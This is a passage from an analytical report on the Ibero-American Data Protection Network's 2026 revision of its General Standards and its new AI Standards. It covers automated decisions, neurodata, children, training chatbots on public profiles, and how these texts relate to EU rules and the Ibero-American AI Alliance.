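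The EDPB task force's remit was limited to cooperation and the exchange of information, much like the network's, and it could not fine OpenAI either. But it produced more visible results, drawing up a joint list of questions for the national investigations and publishing a preliminary report in May 2024.

One of the report's main findings was that OpenAI's warnings to users about false answers helped to prevent misunderstandings but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This finding went further than the network's 2019 guidance, which applied the accuracy principle only to the data that goes into a system.

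EU authorities can also use binding procedures. Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which normally have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, Article 65 lets the EDPB settle the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow its decision. In urgent cases, Article 66 allows a national authority to impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months.

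The network has no way to impose a decision on its members. If Colombia found a violation and Peru disagreed, no body could settle the matter for both countries, and if neither reached a decision, no other member could require one. But the network could have published a common list of questions or a short report without any new powers, so the lack of visible joint findings is harder to excuse than the lack of a joint fine.

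### The 2026 statement on AI-generated images

Some network members have since joined a wider action on generative AI. In 2026, 61 signatories, including Uruguay's URCDP, issued a joint statement on AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their consent. The Global Privacy Assembly coordinated the statement, according to Marcasur's *Uruguay Signs International AI Privacy Warning Over Non-Consensual Intimate Deepfakes* (2026).

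The statement asks organisations to be open about what their systems can do, what safeguards they have and which uses they allow. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's Spanish text, they should also give people an effective way to have harmful content removed, respond quickly to requests and provide stronger protection for children. Peru's government hosts that text on its website, which suggests that the Peruvian authority was also involved but does not prove that the authority signed.

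Some of the same authorities joined in this statement, but it was not an action by the network. It also addressed a gap in the 2023 announcement, since the victim of a fake intimate image may not have used the system that made it. The SIC's investigation of Grok over sexualised images concerns the same kind of harm but, unlike the statement, can lead to an order or a fine.

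## The 2026 standards on AI and personal data

The network approved two non-binding texts in 2026 that deal with AI. In May, members revised the General Standards, their model rules for all uses of personal data, and added provisions on AI throughout. In November, the network announced the AI Standards, which cover only personal data in AI systems.

### How members revised the General Standards

The network agreed to a comprehensive review of the 2017 standards when it adopted its current strategic plan, according to OlarteMoure's *A future of responsible AI and biometrics*. Remolina Angarita wrote the 255-page preparatory study for SEGIB, the standing office of the region's summits. He compares international documents with the constitutions and data protection laws of SEGIB's member countries, then proposes new wording on data protection authorities, neurotechnology, AI and children. The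 annexes include a model law on neurotechnology and a proposed Inter-American convention on personal data, which would bind the states that ratified it. The study's opinions are his own and do not commit SEGIB or its members.

Members approved the revised General Standards in Cartagena, Colombia, on 26 May 2026. The new text covers all four topics in Remolina Angarita's study, so the study probably shaped it.

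The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, the Digital Omnibus, seems to have been another source for the standards. Both texts give people an unconditional right to object when a developer relies on its legitimate interests to build AI, and both define scientific research in almost identical terms that can include research with a commercial aim. *La UE planea convertir décadas de datos personales en combustible* (Arrilucea, 2026) criticises the EU's plans as a way to turn decades of personal data into fuel for AI companies. The network may therefore have borrowed some permissive European ideas along with the protective ones.

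### Automated decisions and human review

In its most useful change, RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026) extends the 2017 right from decisions based solely on automated processing to those based "exclusively or essentially" on it. Under the old wording, a lender could try to avoid the right by having an employee click to approve every refusal. The new wording covers those refusals if the model in effect determines who gets a loan.

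When a person asks for human intervention, the reviewer must be able to understand the main grounds for the system's result, assess it critically and depart from it, giving reasons. A bank, for example, would have to train its reviewers and give them the authority to overrule the model. The standards set no test for whether this works in practice, but an authority could start by checking how often reviewers change a result, since a bank would find it hard to defend a reviewer who had upheld all of the last 10,000 refusals.

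The three exceptions from 2017 remain, and the article still gives no right to human review when national law authorises the automated decision. The ban on discriminatory automated processing now mentions neurodata but still omits gender and disability. Another article recommends interpreting data protection rules from a gender perspective, which is much vaguer than adding gender to the list.

### Bias, traceability and audits

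The revised General Standards extend the accuracy principle to a system's outputs. A controller should act to prevent or reduce undue bias, inaccurate inferences and manifestly false or misleading results, and should periodically evaluate the system's predictions and recommendations. These provisions address cases such as a chatbot inventing a criminal record much better than the 2019 guidance did. The data used to train and test the system should be representative and up to date. But the standards still do not specify how to measure bias or how many errors are acceptable.

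The revision also promotes traceability, meaning that a company keeps enough records to reconstruct how a system produced a result. The recitals describe periodic audits of AI systems as important, but the articles only list audits among the measures a controller may choose to demonstrate compliance. A legislature that copied only the articles would therefore not create a duty to audit.

The 2026 standards tighten the rules on impact assessments. A controller must still carry out an assessment when a high risk is likely, and it must describe how it plans to supervise and trace an AI system. If the risk would be high without suitable safeguards, the controller must consult the authority before starting.

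The standards also introduce a duty for vendors, whose contracts should require them to tell the controller how an AI system generally works, what its limitations are and how good its data is.

### Children and neurodata

On children, RIPD's *Estándares de protección de datos personales* (2017) mainly asked states to put children's best interests first, teach them to use technology safely and provide rules on parental consent. The revision adds practical measures such as protective default settings, limits on behavioural advertising, age checks where relevant and recommendation systems that avoid harmful content. Under the revision, companies should choose among these measures according to the risk, and children should not be subject to significant decisions based only on automated processing unless there are reinforced safeguards.

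The network had taken up neurodata before the revision. RIPD's *Declaración Neurodatos* describes how devices that connect the brain to a computer have spread from medicine to healthy consumers, alongside wearables for mental wellbeing and virtual reality systems. The revised General Standards classify neurodata as sensitive and identify four high-risk uses, which national laws could prohibit:

- unduly inferring mental states or intimate convictions;
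- unduly changing a person's will, decisions or behaviour;
- mass monitoring at work, in education or by government;
- identifying people by their neural patterns.

The word "unduly" leaves much room for interpretation. A headband that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep infers a mental state, but few people would call that undue. An employer would find it much harder to justify using the same headband to rank drivers by their attention.

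The 2026 standards also probably contain a drafting error. The 2017 standards let a controller use sensitive data with the person's express written consent, but the new list of exceptions omits consent. Read literally, it would prevent a customer from agreeing to let a meditation headset record her brain activity, unless national law added an exception. The article on data portability has the wrong heading, "right to object", which suggests that the final edit was hurried.

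### The AI Standards of November 2026

The network unanimously approved the AI Standards, according to the AEPD's *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros*, published on 12 November 2026. The standards explain how to apply data protection when companies and public administrations use AI. The announcement summarises the main rules but does not give their full wording, so many definitions and exceptions remain unclear.

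One rule requires organizations to protect personal data they infer. If a supermarket's model infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, the supermarket has to protect that inference even though she never supplied it. Under the revised General Standards, the supermarket should also check that the inference is accurate, relevant and proportionate. Those standards still exclude inferred data from portability, and it is unclear whether the AI Standards do the same.

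Under the standards, a company also may not train AI on personal data merely because the data is public. It needs a separate legal basis, and it would be wise to record that basis for each source it copies.

People must also be able to know whether an AI system has used their data. A developer can tell them only if it has kept track of its sources. Even then, a search of a large training set for "María García" would return thousands of different people, and the developer might have to ask for more personal data to find the right one. It is unclear whether companies must tell people without being asked.

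People subject to automated decisions must be able to challenge the system's conclusions and demand real human intervention. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask a recruiter to read her CV and reconsider. In September 2026, Spain's AEPD sent a company a warning about a tool the company might introduce to screen and evaluate CVs, according to the agency's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026).

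The AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, has argued that manual review alone cannot control AI at scale and that people will have to automate much of the supervision, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*. Automated supervision is compatible with the rule if software looks for problems across thousands of decisions and a person handles each challenge. A company that used a second model to answer the challenges would not be providing real human intervention.

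The AI Standards also give specific guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. An agent that books a holiday might send a passport number to an airline, a hotel and an insurer, and it can be hard to tell which company is responsible for each use. The AEPD published its own guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. According to Badin's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, the guidance advises controllers to analyse who is controller and who is processor when an agent uses other companies' services, and to document the data flows. The network may have taken a similar approach, since the AEPD runs its secretariat.

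The AI Standards also give specific guidance on biometrics, emotion recognition and neurodata. Emotion recognition does not fit easily under biometrics, because the General Standards define biometric data as data that can identify someone, and a shop camera could label a customer angry without identifying her. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It is unclear whether the AI Standards recommend a similar ban.

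### A chatbot trained on public profiles

Suppose a firm copies two million public social media profiles from Brazil, Colombia and Spain to train a chatbot. One belongs to a teacher who posts about her lessons, her church and her sister's illness.

The AI Standards settle one question immediately: the firm cannot justify the training just by pointing out that anyone could read the profiles. It could hardly obtain consent from two million people, so it would probably rely on its legitimate interests. The revised General Standards set three conditions for this:

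- The interest must be lawful and concern a real activity.
- No less intrusive alternative may be reasonable and equally effective.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the firm's interest.

The firm easily meets the first condition, because building a chatbot is a real activity. It would fail the second if licensed or anonymised text worked just as well. The third depends partly on what people reasonably expect. A teacher who made her profile public so that former pupils could find her probably did not expect a company to train a chatbot on it.

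Whether the firm can use this argument depends on national law, so the same dataset could currently be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Brazil's data protection law recognises legitimate interests and waives the need for consent when people have manifestly made their own data public, though they keep their other rights. Colombia's Law 1581 generally requires prior consent and does not offer legitimate interests as an alternative. It exempts data "of a public nature", but the firm would have to argue that an open profile qualifies. In Spain, the GDPR allows the firm to rely on legitimate interests if it passes a similar three-part test. Cotino wants European rules that make it easier to train models on personal data, so the law in Spain could change.

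The teacher's posts about church reveal her religion, which is sensitive data. The revised General Standards let controllers use sensitive data that the person has manifestly made public, an exception the 2017 version did not have. The firm could use this exception for the church posts, but not for her sister's illness, because the sister did not publish that. To comply, the firm would have to filter out what people write about others, which is difficult across two million profiles.

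The firm must also limit what it collects. Under the General Standards, using AI does not by itself justify mass or indiscriminate collection. A chatbot can learn to write without phone numbers and home addresses, so the firm should remove them. The standards do not indicate whether two million profiles is too many.

If the teacher finds out and objects, she does not have to give a reason. But this "unconditional" right is considerably weaker than it sounds, because the firm can delete her profile from its dataset but may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned from her data. The General Standards allow for cases where complete removal is not technically feasible and call for reasonable measures to make the right effective. For example, the firm might leave her out of the next version and block answers about her in the current one.

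National authorities would have to decide whether those measures were enough, and what to do if the training was unlawful from the start. In the EU, the EDPB accepted in a December 2024 opinion that an authority may be able to order a developer to erase the model itself. In Latin America, the available penalties depend on each country's law.

If the firm were based outside the region, the authorities would also need laws that apply to it. Ecuador's 2026 regulation on personal data in AI systems covers developers and users of AI that process Ecuadorians' data, wherever the provider is located, according to OlarteMoure's *Protection of personal data in AI systems in Ecuador*.

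### Are the AI Standards the first of their kind?

The AEPD calls the AI Standards the first international instrument to address data protection in AI comprehensively and systematically, in a structured set of provisions. Several international texts on the subject came earlier, so the claim to be first depends on those qualifications.

The Council of Europe published guidelines on AI and data protection in January 2019. They cover the same subject as the 2026 standards and address developers as well as legislators, but they are short and general. The Council's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law more broadly, and only one article focuses on privacy and personal data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion is much more detailed, but it answers a limited set of questions from the Irish authority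 about AI models under EU law.

The strongest challenge to the claim is the network's own Specific Guidelines of 2019, which already applied the General Standards to AI article by article. Those guidelines were advice for controllers, whereas the AEPD describes the new text as normative in format. The claim is therefore plausible if it means that the new text is the first comprehensive set of model rules, but it would be an exaggeration to suggest that nobody had dealt with the subject systematically before.

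### Reactions, the Madrid summit and the AI Alliance

It is unclear how companies and civil society groups have received the AI Standards. Eleven days after the announcement, *Víctor Fernando Calderón, experto en tecnología, aclara* (Huergo, 2026) quoted a technology expert who made the same point about public data and AI training, but he may have been talking about existing law. Lawyers and the legal press had more time to respond to the May revision. LegalToday's *La Red Iberoamericana actualiza el marco común de privacidad* (2026) highlights neurodata, AI and automated decisions, and the law firm Marval counts the revision among the May meeting's most significant outcomes.

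It is also unclear whether the region's leaders endorsed either text at their November 2026 summit in Madrid. The revised General Standards had been available since May. According to Triana (2026), in *Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial*, the summit was due to consider its own AI agreement on 4 November. That was eight days before the network's announcement, so the leaders could hardly have endorsed the AI Standards as a published text.

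That agreement created the Ibero-American AI Alliance. Twenty countries launched it on 3 November with voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year, but Argentina and Paraguay did not join, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). Ministers then sent the text to the summit for adoption, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026).

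The Alliance is a project of governments and has no known formal link to the network's standards. Its main aim is to strengthen the region's digital and cultural sovereignty. According to ABC Color's *Los países iberoamericanos tratarán de lanzar en Madrid su primera alianza* (2026), governments also wanted it to address rights, security and privacy, so it overlaps with the network's work.

The two could conflict over training data. A model that reflects the region's languages and cultures needs a lot of local text, and much of what is easily available online contains personal data. If the Alliance paid for such a model, its developers would face the same questions as the chatbot firm.

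Argentina's data protection authority sits on the network's executive committee and presumably supported the AI Standards, since the vote was unanimous. Argentina's government, however, declined to join the Alliance. The authority can still apply the network's advice under Argentine law, but it may get little political support for doing so.
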